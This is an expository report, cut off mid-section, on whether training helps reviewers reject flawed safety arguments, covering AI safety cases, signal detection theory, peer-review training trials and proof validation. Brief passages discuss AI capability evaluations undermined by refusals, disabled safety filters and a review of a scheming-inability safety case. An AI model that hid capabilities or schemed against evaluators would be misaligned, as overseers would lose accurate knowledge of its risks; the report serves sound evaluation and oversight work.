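# Can People Be Trained to Reject Flawed Safety Arguments Reliably?

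## What would it mean to reject flawed safety arguments reliably?

A safety argument is reasoning from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before a company releases a powerful AI system, someone has to explain why the test results support that conclusion. The developer usually writes the argument and has a stake in the answer, and other people have to judge whether it holds. Evidence on whether training makes those people better judges comes from medicine, mathematics teaching, psychology and safety engineering as well as from AI. Interpreting that evidence requires a measure of good judgement, and the number of flaws a reviewer catches is a poor one, even though it is the obvious choice.

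### Safety arguments and safety cases

A safety case is a structured document that sets out a safety argument with its claims, reasoning steps and evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They quote a defence-standard definition under which a safety case must provide a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given environment. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document is produced as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

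*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components of an AI safety case: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Typically the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

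An invented example shows the parts at work. Suppose a company wants to sell access to a new AI model, and must show that the model could not break into the control network of an electricity supplier. One page of its safety case runs like this:

- *Claim:* The model cannot carry out an intrusion into an industrial control network.
- *Evidence:* Security staff set the model 40 practice intrusions, all easier than a real one. It completed none.
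- *Reasoning step:* A model that cannot complete the easy practice intrusions cannot complete a real one.

The numbers are accurate and the reasoning step looks sound. However, according to an appendix, the model refused 31 of the 40 tasks because the company had trained it to decline requests for help with hacking, and the testers counted every refusal as a failure. The tests therefore show how the model responded to plain requests, but little about what it could do for a user who found a wording the model wouldn't refuse.

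*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this type of reasoning an inability argument, and its template includes the step that the invented page lacks. The developer must retrain the model specifically to do the practice tasks, show that it still fails, and give grounds for thinking that such retraining brings out whatever ability the model has. In real documents, steps like this are hard to find among the many others. For example, the chapter on misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has eight numbered claims, two of which have four subclaims each.

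### Persuasive, valid, sound, true

The defence definition asks for a case that is both compelling and valid, but a case can have either quality without the other. An argument is compelling if people who read it tend to believe its conclusion. The invented page would probably persuade many readers, with its count of zero in 40 trials and its practice tasks chosen to be easy.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Adding the premise "whatever the model failed to do in these tests, it cannot do" makes the argument on the invented page valid. But that premise is false, so the argument is still unsound. The flaw is now in a premise rather than in the reasoning, and a reader who checks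 only whether each step follows will miss it.

Safety arguments are rarely meant as deductive proofs. They are usually meant to show that a harm is unlikely or that a risk is very low. Such an argument is sound, in a broader sense than the deductive one, if its premises are true or well supported and its conclusion follows to the degree claimed. For example, if a system fails at a task forty times despite real effort, that might support the conclusion that it "probably cannot" do the task, but would fall well short of showing that it "cannot".

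Reviewers can't detect some false premises just by reading an argument carefully. For example, an argument may rest on the claim that filters block dangerous requests when the filters are actually off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reported a lapse of this kind that lasted eleven months. A reviewer can catch such a lapse only by asking for records or having the authority to demand them.

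A bad argument can also reach a true conclusion. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, which argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations. It found the report's evidence, which included a small survey on the use of the model, inadequate, and wrote that it would likely have disagreed on that evidence alone. Rejecting the argument was correct even though the model posed little danger. Whether a released system later causes harm is therefore a poor standard for scoring reviewers, since most flawed safety arguments may well concern systems that do no harm.

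### Catching more flaws without judging better

A reviewer can err by accepting a flawed argument or by rejecting a sound one. Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the theory's standard formulas and applications such as medical diagnosis and factory inspection. Here the hit rate is the share of flawed arguments that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound arguments rejected.

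In the theory, a reviewer forms an overall impression of how dubious each argument is and rejects those that pass some threshold. Flawed arguments look more dubious on average, but the two groups overlap: some sound arguments read badly and some flawed ones read beautifully. A reviewer who lowers the threshold will reject more of both. The position of the threshold is the reviewer's response bias, a general readiness to reject or accept whatever the quality of the argument. How far apart the two groups lie in the reviewer's eyes is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

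d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who rejects flawed and sound arguments equally often has a d′ of 0, no matter how many flaws they catch. A hit rate of 93% with a false-alarm rate of 31% gives a d′ of 2.

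Before a training course, a reviewer might reject 60% of flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones, giving a sensitivity of 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.10. After the course, the same reviewer might reject 80% of flawed arguments but also 45% of sound ones, giving a sensitivity of 0.842 − (−0.126), or about 0.97. The reviewer has become more suspicious but no better at telling flawed arguments from sound ones. If the untrained reviewer had instead been told to be stricter until they rejected 45% of sound arguments, they would have caught about 83% of the flawed ones, slightly more than after the course.

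Instruction can make people more or less willing to reject something without improving their ability to judge it. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a re-analysis of earlier trials of a popular online game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation. In all but two cases, players grew more sceptical of news without getting better at separating true from false.

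A small change in d′ still calls for caution, because the measure is independent of the threshold only if impressions of flawed and of sound arguments both follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-spread assumption as particularly doubtful. Researchers cannot test it with accept-or-reject verdicts alone, but they can if they ask reviewers to rate their confidence in each argument.

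### What the decision-maker receives

A board or regulator sees the arguments that survive review and needs to know how many of them are flawed. That depends on the base rate, the share of all submitted arguments that are flawed. If 200 of every 1,000 submissions are flawed, the base rate is 20%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments rejected | 60% | 80% |
| Sound arguments rejected | 20% | 45% |
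| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Flawed arguments accepted, of 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Sound arguments accepted, of 800 | 640 | 440 |
| Flawed share of accepted arguments | 11% | 8% |
| Flawed share of rejected arguments | 43% | 31% |

The course halves the number of flawed arguments that get through, but it also cuts the number of sound ones by almost a third. As a result, the flawed share of arguments reaching the decision-maker falls only from about 11% to 8%. Rejections also become less informative, because after the course more than two-thirds of them fall on sound arguments. A board that noticed this would have some reason to start overruling the reviewer's rejections.

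The 20% is an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure for AI safety arguments. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) offers some rough guides from published science. It cites a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and it treats retraction as a lower bound on serious flaws. It also cites a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription. Safety arguments for new AI systems rest on younger methods than most of that literature, so a higher rate of flaws would not be surprising.

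### How reliable is reliable enough?

In the worked example, the course prevents 40 wrong acceptances and causes 200 additional wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance is more than five times as harmful as a wrong rejection. The ratio is surely far higher than five for a system that might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but it may be lower for a modest update to a customer-service program. A wrong rejection does little harm if the developer can return in two weeks with a better test, but much more if the delay withholds a useful medical tool for a year.

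Ord and colleagues supply a way to bring the size of the harm into the calculation. Let X be a catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety argument offers, at best, an estimate of P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe given that the argument is sound. For example, an analysis might put that chance at one in a billion. If the analysis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a critical flaw, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the analysis. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

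For a decision-maker who relies on a reviewer, P(not A) is the share of accepted arguments that are flawed, which is 8% in the example. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible ceiling on the probability that a deployed system causes a catastrophe. Even if sound arguments guaranteed safety, accepted systems would stay under that ceiling on average only if fewer than about 1.2% of those accepted on flawed arguments caused a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues sketch a far stricter limit, under which the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year. To meet that limit, fewer than roughly one in 830,000 of the systems accepted on flawed arguments could cause such an event each year.

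Reviewers can therefore be called reliable if the share of flawed arguments among those they accept and their false-alarm rate both stay below set limits. The first limit depends on the harm at stake, and the second on the consequences of rejecting sound arguments. Suppose 20% of arguments are flawed, and a regulator will tolerate flaws in 1% of accepted arguments and the rejection of 20% of sound ones. Reviewers must then catch about 97% of flawed arguments, which requires a d′ of about 2.7. A training course that raised their d′ from 1.1 to 1.5 would be a real achievement, but they would still be far below the required level.

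### Seeded errors and transfer

To estimate a hit rate, researchers need texts whose flaws they already know, and real safety cases don't come with a list of their flaws. Researchers therefore usually plant a fixed number of flaws, called seeded errors, in a document, give it to trained and untrained readers, and count how many of them each group reports. Trials of training for scientific peer reviewers work this way. The count is objective, and randomly assigning readers to training makes the comparison between groups fair.

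If every text in such a study contains planted flaws, readers have no sound texts to reject wrongly, so researchers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate or, therefore, d′. A reader who objected to every paragraph would get a perfect score. Adding sound control texts helps only if they resemble the flawed ones in other respects. Seabrooke and colleagues point to an early test of the misinformation game in which researchers had made up the false headlines but taken the true ones from heavily covered news stories. Many participants would already have known the true ones, so the test could not properly measure how well they could tell true headlines from false ones. Control texts taken from real documents may also contain flaws that nobody planted, so an objection counted as a false alarm may be correct.

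Planted flaws may also be cruder than natural ones, since it is easy to change a number or delete a control group. Clymer and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, describe a different weakness in safety cases, in which the argument omits an important consideration and evaluators do not notice. In other natural flaws, a claim appears better supported than it is. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that a six-person team spent about a day a week for three months on a Google DeepMind safety case. The team concluded that a central premise about human oversight rested on an intuitive analogy, although the case listed threat modelling and examples as its evidence. A reader who can find most planted flaws in an afternoon might still miss a flaw like this.

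Reliability also depends on transfer, the use of a trained skill on problems that differ from those practised. A reviewer who has studied the invented intrusion tests will probably notice the next set of tests that counts refusals as failures. But new AI systems bring new kinds of evidence, in which the same mistake can take an unfamiliar form. One defect METR found in the February report was that Anthropic, in summarising survey results, had counted a missing response to a question as a negative one. The error is the same as in the invented example, missing information recorded as a "no", but a staff survey looks nothing like a hacking test, so a reviewer trained only on hacking tests might miss it.

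## Do trained peer reviewers catch more errors?

Peer reviewers are researchers who read papers submitted to a journal and advise the editor on whether to publish them. Their position resembles that of someone reviewing a safety case, because the authors want approval, the reviewer sees mostly what the authors chose to write down, and another person makes the decision. Medical journals have run experiments on their reviewers since the 1990s, several of which used papers with deliberately inserted errors. These experiments offer some of the most direct evidence on whether training helps people find flaws in a long technical document.

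### The BMJ trial

The largest trial of reviewer training took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published papers, each describing a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work. They disguised the papers and added nine major and five minor errors of method to each. Of the 1,256 reviewers they considered, 609 agreed to take part (a later paper on the same trial counts 607). The researchers randomly assigned them to a workshop, a self-taught package or a control group that received no training.

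Reviewers assessed the first paper before any training. The full-day workshop covered what *BMJ* editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial critically. Participants also received a CD-ROM for practice at home. The self-taught package came by post and was based on the same materials. Reviewers were sent the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

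*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the three groups did about equally well on the first paper, where the average reviewer caught 2.58 of the nine major errors. After the training, the groups' results differed.

| | Control | Workshop | Self-taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found in third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
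| Rated quality of review, second paper (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Recommended rejecting second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more major error than untrained reviewers, but still missed about six of the nine. Editors also rated the trained reviewers' work more highly, but by less than 0.4 points, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor.

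By the third paper, the trained groups' lead had shrunk to between a half and two-thirds of an error. It was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for performance on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. The trained groups found more errors in the third paper than in the second, and the gap narrowed because the control group improved more, although the usual summary is that the benefit had faded by six months. The third paper may have been easier, so the figures can't show whether trained reviewers forgot what they had learned or untrained reviewers picked it up from reviewing two bad papers.

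Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns participants to the groups it compares. In each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues particularly warn editors against relying on reviewers to notice errors concerning a study's context. This is discouraging for safety cases, where the damaging flaw may be a consideration the document omits.

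Many participants also dropped out. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016), a review of such trials, reports that 418 of the 609 were analysed. Reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). Schroter and colleagues suggest that the people who didn't return the second review may have been those who never used the self-taught package. If so, the table overstates how effective the package was.

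### Do low counts mean that reviewers missed the errors?

Reviewers also found few of the planted errors in other studies. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) put eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 of the *BMJ*'s reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two weaknesses on average, and no one found more than five, according to the summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). One group did not know it was in a study, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the others, so the artificial setting probably does not explain the low counts. In *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* an entirely invented paper about a migraine treatment. About two-thirds of the roughly 200 who responded did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

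Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford and one of the reviewers in the eight-error experiment, has objected to this way of counting. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled that she had told the editors the paper was beyond repair, listed three fatal flaws and offered more detail if they wanted it, but they never asked. According to her, many reviewers would have done the same, so a short list of errors may come from a reviewer who had already found enough to reject the paper.

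She is surely right that some reviewers stop early because a paper is hopeless, and Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened in their own trial. But it can't explain most of the shortfall. Reviewers who stop early for that reason should be among those recommending rejection, and in the *BMJ* trial, reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not. Baxt and colleagues saw the same pattern. Reviewers who wanted to reject the invented paper identified 39% of its major errors, while those who wanted to accept it identified 17%.

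The objection is a bigger problem for the measured effect of training. Part of the *BMJ* workshop explained what editors want from a review. A reviewer who learns that editors want a full list may start reporting errors they would previously have noticed but left out, which would raise their count even if they were no better at finding errors.

An editor needs only one good reason to reject a paper. A fuller list of flaws matters more for a safety case, because a developer whose case fails will usually repair the flaws the reviewer named and resubmit it with the rest. The *BMJ* papers were also unusually easy to reject, since each contained nine major errors. If trained reviewers find a typical major error about a third of the time, as they did in this study, a document with only one such error would get past most of them.

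### Sharper or merely stricter?

All three papers should have been rejected, and trained reviewers recommended rejection more often than the control group did. The effect lasted through the third paper, where 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the control group. The gap was just as wide on the second paper.

The trial included no sound papers, so it provides a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. Suppose untrained reviewers would have recommended rejecting 20% of comparable sound papers. If the self-taught group would have done the same, its sensitivity on the second paper was about 2.25, against 1.55 for the control group, a large gain. But if the self-taught group would have recommended rejecting 44% of the sound papers, the two groups were equally sensitive and the package changed only response bias, the general readiness to reject. The trial rules out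 neither possibility.

Trained reviewers named more of the planted errors, at least on the second paper. This is better evidence of real improvement than a verdict alone, but it has a similar weakness. The researchers counted only planted errors, so unfounded criticisms did not lower a reviewer's score.

The timing suggests that the trained reviewers rejected more papers because they had become stricter. Between the second and third papers, their lead in errors found shrank but their lead in rejections did not, as one would expect if the lasting lesson was that the *BMJ* has high standards. This is weak evidence, because a reviewer who finds even one fatal flaw has grounds to reject, and the trained reviewers still found more errors on the third paper.

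Reviewers' readiness to reject a paper can change without any change in the number of errors they find. In the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, all the reviewers judged the same flawed paper, but some received it without its authors' names. Those reviewers found about as many weaknesses as the others, yet their odds of recommending rejection were half as high, although the confidence interval just reached the point of no difference.

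Researchers could have settled the matter by sending some reviewers the original papers without the planted errors. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Conitzer, 2023) shows that this is feasible. It describes an experiment in which 108 researchers scored either a flawed or a corrected version of the same paper. The experiment tested whether reviewers cling to their first scores, and nobody received training, but the first scores show how hard the judgement can be. A randomly chosen reader of the corrected version gave a higher overall score than a randomly chosen reader of the flawed version about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a similar comparison for AI systems, which review a clean copy of each paper and three copies with planted errors. It estimates false positives from their objections to the clean copy.

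### The Cochrane review

*What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review from Cochrane, an organisation that compiles such reviews of health research, covers ten randomised trials published up to April 2022. Eight trained journal reviewers and two trained reviewers of grant applications. Only one trial contributed to the estimate for error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.70, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90).

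This was the *BMJ* trial, and the figures appear to come from its third paper, with the workshop and self-taught groups merged. Schroter and colleagues had concluded from the same paper that evidence of a benefit was no longer apparent. Merging the groups makes the comparison more precise, and Cochrane's interval excludes zero. Considering both analyses, a small benefit probably remained after six months. Even at the top of the interval, trained reviewers would have found about 3.6 of the nine errors.

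Cochrane rates this evidence as "low certainty", which means that the true effect could be substantially different from the estimate. The rating uses the GRADE scheme, which has four levels (high, moderate, low and very low). Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and assessors mark it down for problems such as missing participants, small samples or doubtful measures. The confidence interval reflects only chance variation, so an interval of 0.20 to 0.90 does not allow for the possibility that the reviewers who dropped out would have changed the result, or that one journal's workshop is a poor guide to other courses.

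Cochrane found that training had little or no effect on the rated quality of reviews, again with low certainty. Ratings were 0.13 standard deviations higher with training in the *BMJ* trial and 0.15 lower across five smaller trials with 258 reviewers in total. Both confidence intervals included zero. These ratings are also a doubtful measure of whether reviewers find flaws. In the *BMJ* trial, editors rated whether a review discussed matters such as the importance and originality of the work, and whether its comments were constructive and backed by reasons. A courteous, well-organised review can score well on most of this and still miss an error that invalidates the paper.

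In the one trial of a training video, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed the video to some of 75 public health professors. They found that it improved the professors' agreement with one another and their scoring accuracy, meaning how well a score matched the official definition of each point on the rating scale. Cochrane considers the effect on agreement very uncertain. Even if that effect is real, reviewers who use a scale in the same way may still miss the same errors.

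### Feedback and mentoring

A single day of instruction may be the wrong kind of training. Reviewing is a skill, and people usually learn skills through practice and feedback. The journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* tried several forms of practice with feedback.

The simplest training was written feedback from editors. *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews* (Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher, 2002) reports two randomised trials in which reviewers in the control groups saw only the other reviews of a paper and the editor's decision letter. In the first trial, reviewers with poor ratings received brief feedback. Their average rating fell by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, while the control group's rose by 0.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second trial, reviewers with average ratings received fuller and more supportive comments but improved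 no more than the control group.

The journal then tried mentoring. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, paired new reviewers with volunteers from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. For each of the new reviewer's first three reviews, both reviewed the same paper and were supposed to discuss it. The 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 out of 5 for review quality, and the 22 in the control group averaged 3.4. With so few people, the trial could have missed a difference of up to about 0.6 points.

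These trials are a fairly weak test of practice with feedback. The mentored reviewers contacted their mentors an average of 2.6 times over three reviews, and nobody checked what they discussed. Houry and colleagues argue that reviewers would need prompt, detailed feedback and a quick chance to try again, which is hard for journals that depend on unpaid volunteers to provide. All three trials also relied on editors' ratings. They could not show whether reviewers got better at finding errors, because nobody knew which errors the papers contained.

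### Has anyone tested longer training?

The training available to most reviewers is shorter than anything the *BMJ* tried. Willis, Cobey and colleagues (2023) found 20 openly accessible courses and guides for reviewers, and 13 of them took less than an hour.

*Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a course for doctoral students in Berlin. The course lasted about 18 weeks, with 12 hours of lectures, 12 hours of small-group workshops, and homework. In the workshops, students and an experienced mentor wrote reviews of papers that the *BMJ* was considering. Students also reviewed one paper alone before the course and another afterwards. Two editors scored these reviews without knowing which were written before the course. Among the 78 students who completed both reviews, the average score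 rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5. Forty-six students improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 got worse.

That is encouraging, but the study had no control group. Students might have improved over a semester of doctoral work anyway, as the untrained control group did in the *BMJ* trial, where its ratings rose by 0.17 points by the third review. The students' second assessment came straight after the last workshop, so it could not show whether the gains lasted, and nobody counted the errors they found. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* (Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues, 2024) followed 55 trainees through two mentored reviews, also without a control group.

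The Berlin students' agreement that they felt able to review a paper rose from 2.5 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, but confidence is poor evidence of skill. About four in five *BMJ* reviewers who took either form of training expected their reviews to improve, but the improvement was slight. Workshops at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* were popular with attendees but, according to Houry and colleagues, did not lead to better reviews.

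Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a course as long as Peerspectives, with or without seeded errors. Using seeded errors could also give students feedback that genuine submissions do not allow. When students review a new paper, a mentor can offer only an opinion about what they missed. With seeded papers, students could check their review against the list of planted errors and then try another paper. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes test manuscripts as a way to measure how accurately reviewers identify faults. The closest anyone has come to testing such manuscripts as practice material is a pilot with doctors training in neurology, reported by Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017) in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*. It did not demonstrate better reviews, but pilots are seldom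 large enough to rule out a moderate benefit.

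## Can people learn to tell valid proofs from invalid ones?

A mathematical proof is a chain of statements meant to show that a theorem must be true. Proof validation means reading a purported proof to decide whether it is correct. It resembles reviewing a safety case because the reader has to judge both the individual steps and whether together they support the conclusion. Researchers can usually tell whether a short proof is correct, so they can score acceptances as well as rejections. This was harder in the peer-review trials, because nobody could tell which of a reviewer's criticisms were unfounded when the researchers hadn't planned for them.

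In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) explain why the standard for a valid proof is so clear. Mathematicians stipulate their definitions, so those definitions can't be wrong, whereas people can argue endlessly about whether a definition of democracy is complete. In the Seldens' experience, two mathematicians who disagree about a proof will often go through it together, filling in steps until they agree or find a mistake they can't repair. If training can make people better at judging technical arguments, it should work for proofs.

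### Students start at chance

The Seldens interviewed eight American undergraduates who were a few weeks into a proof-writing course. Each read four short proofs, written by earlier students, of the same theorem: if the square of a positive whole number n is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Only one proof was correct. Of the others, one had many algebraic errors, one skipped the crucial step, and one proved the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is its square.

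On first reading, 15 of the students' 32 verdicts were correct, 8 were wrong and 9 were undecided. The interviewer then asked them to explain their thinking, answered questions about mathematical conventions and let them look at all four proofs again. By the end, 26 verdicts were correct.

These totals are less impressive than they look, because the interviewer did not accept "unsure" at the end and wrong verdicts fell only from eight to six. A student who rejected every proof would have scored 75%. The results for each proof are more encouraging. The students rejected the flawed proofs 10 times out of 24 at first and 18 times at the end, while the number who accepted the correct proof rose from five to all eight. If they had only become stricter, some of them should have begun to reject the correct proof. However, one correct proof and eight students are too few to estimate a false-alarm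 rate reliably.

It is also unclear how much the students would have improved alone. The interviewer was their teacher, and there was no control group. One student accepted the converse proof because it looked like an earlier one. She eventually reversed her verdict after the surprised interviewer asked her about it, a prompt that a reviewer working alone would not get.

The students said they read proofs step by step and checked that everything had support. The Seldens thought these descriptions sounded competent, but the students' first verdicts were no better than chance. Most of the errors they noticed were local, such as a misused symbol. They rarely noticed when an argument led to the wrong conclusion, and one student wrote that the proof of the converse was "the easiest for me to understand". Only two students recognised it as a proof of the converse, the same two who had proved the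 theorem themselves beforehand.

People can also reject a flawed proof for a bad reason, so counting correct verdicts can overstate how well they judge proofs. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an experiment, published by Weber and Alcock in 2005, in which 13 mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a legitimate mathematical reason. Weber also cites work by Martin and Harel (1989) with trainee primary-school teachers, who would accept flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format and reject valid ones written as paragraphs.

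### Checking the reason between two lines

A short flawed proof shows what the students were missing. The theorem is that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. The proof, slightly condensed, goes like this:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes. Multiply them all together and add 4, and call the result a.
2. Dividing a by 4 leaves remainder 1.
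3. Any number with remainder 1 must have at least one prime factor with remainder 1.
4. None of the primes in the list divides a.
5. So no prime that leaves remainder 1 divides a, which contradicts line 3.

The theorem is true, but the proof is invalid. The proof comes from *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), where Inglis and Alcock write that between one line and the next, a reader must notice that the new line needs a reason, work out what reason the author had in mind, and decide whether that reason is true.

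Line 2 has no stated reason. The author presumably reasoned that multiplying numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 always gives another such number (5 × 13 is 65, which is 4 × 16 + 1), and that adding 4 doesn't change the remainder. Both facts are true, so the line is correct.

Line 3 also needs a reason, although it reads like a well-known fact. A number that leaves remainder 1 is odd, so each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3. Line 3 holds only if a product of primes that all leave remainder 3 can never leave remainder 1. The proof fails here because 3 × 3 is 9, which leaves remainder 1. If 5 were the only prime in the list, for instance, a would be 9, and no contradiction would follow.

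The mistake is easy to miss because a very similar statement is true. Every number that leaves remainder 3 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3, and a reader who half remembers this may accept line 3.

### How mathematicians read

Inglis and Alcock showed this proof and five others to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University in England. Four of the others were the Seldens' proofs, and the fifth was a calculus argument. Cameras under the screen recorded where each person looked.

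| Proof | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Tangle of algebraic errors | 12 | 9 |
| Converse of the theorem | 12 | 7 |
| Primes, with the false line 3 | 12 | 10 |
| The proof the Seldens consider correct | 5 | 7 |
| Missing step | 7 | 14 |
| Calculus argument | 6 | 7 |

All the mathematicians rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes, while the students rejected them about half the time. The mathematicians were divided on the others. Five of the 12 rejected the proof that the Seldens consider correct, a slightly higher rate than among the students. If the Seldens are right about that proof, the mathematicians were far better than the students at catching flaws but no better at accepting a valid proof. Inglis and Alcock consider the validity of the last three proofs debatable and did not score anyone's answers.

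Mathematicians and students spent similar amounts of time reading, but mathematicians shifted their gaze between lines an average of 78.8 times per proof, about 50% more than the students' 53.3. The extra shifts were mainly between neighbouring lines. Students spent 55% of their time on formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians, who gave more attention to the words that express the logic.

For the proof about primes, Inglis and Alcock also counted how often readers went from a line back to the previous one and then returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at places where the new line needed a reason than at places where it did not. For students the difference was 5.0. The researchers take this as a sign that mathematicians put more effort into finding unstated reasons. Part of the gap may exist because six of the eight places needed a reason and mathematicians moved back and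 forth more in general. Eye movements also cannot show whether a reader found the right reason, and a student who copied the mathematicians' movements exactly could still miss it.

Asking experts how they work may be a poor way to design a course. Several mathematicians whom Weber interviewed said they first skim a proof to get the overall picture. But in the eye-tracking study, mathematicians had typically used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not match this description.

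### Why experts disagree

The proof with the missing step goes directly from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". The gap can be filled with a standard fact, that a prime number which divides a product must divide one of the numbers multiplied. The step needs that fact because it can fail for numbers that aren't prime. For example, 4 divides 2 × 2 but does not divide 2. The Seldens reject the proof because filling the gap amounts to proving the theorem. Another mathematician could agree with them on all the facts and still think the author was entitled to leave this one out. One participant similarly complained that the calculus argument had many assumptions "hidden under the hood".

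Mathematicians seem to disagree about proofs partly because they apply different standards, not just because some overlook problems that others see. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one proof in undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most kept their verdict, whereas people who had merely missed the problem should have changed their minds. Some may just have been reluctant to back down, but that would not explain the difference between pure and applied mathematicians.

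In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, and they knew their colleagues might not share their views on these two.

Experts therefore seem reliable when a proof contains a false step, but less so when it omits a reason. Safety cases omit many reasons, and they have no long-settled conventions about which ones readers can be expected to fill in, so two competent reviewers could disagree about a safety case without either making a mistake. More practice at finding errors would not resolve such disagreements unless it also taught reviewers a common standard for what an author must spell out.

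Mathematicians also don't always check a proof themselves. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) found that one strategy mathematicians use is to rely on the authority of others who have read the proof. This saves a lot of work, but if ten people all trust the same careful reader, only one person has checked the proof.

### Training people to explain each line

If students fail because they don't look for unstated reasons, a course could teach them to look. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), Hodds, Alcock and Inglis tested a course that took 15 to 20 minutes and used slides or a booklet. It told students to stop after every line of a proof and explain it to themselves, using earlier lines or their own knowledge. Students were to ask themselves whether they understood the ideas in the line, why those ideas were used and how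 they connected with other ideas. They then saw an example and practised on a proof, without feedback.

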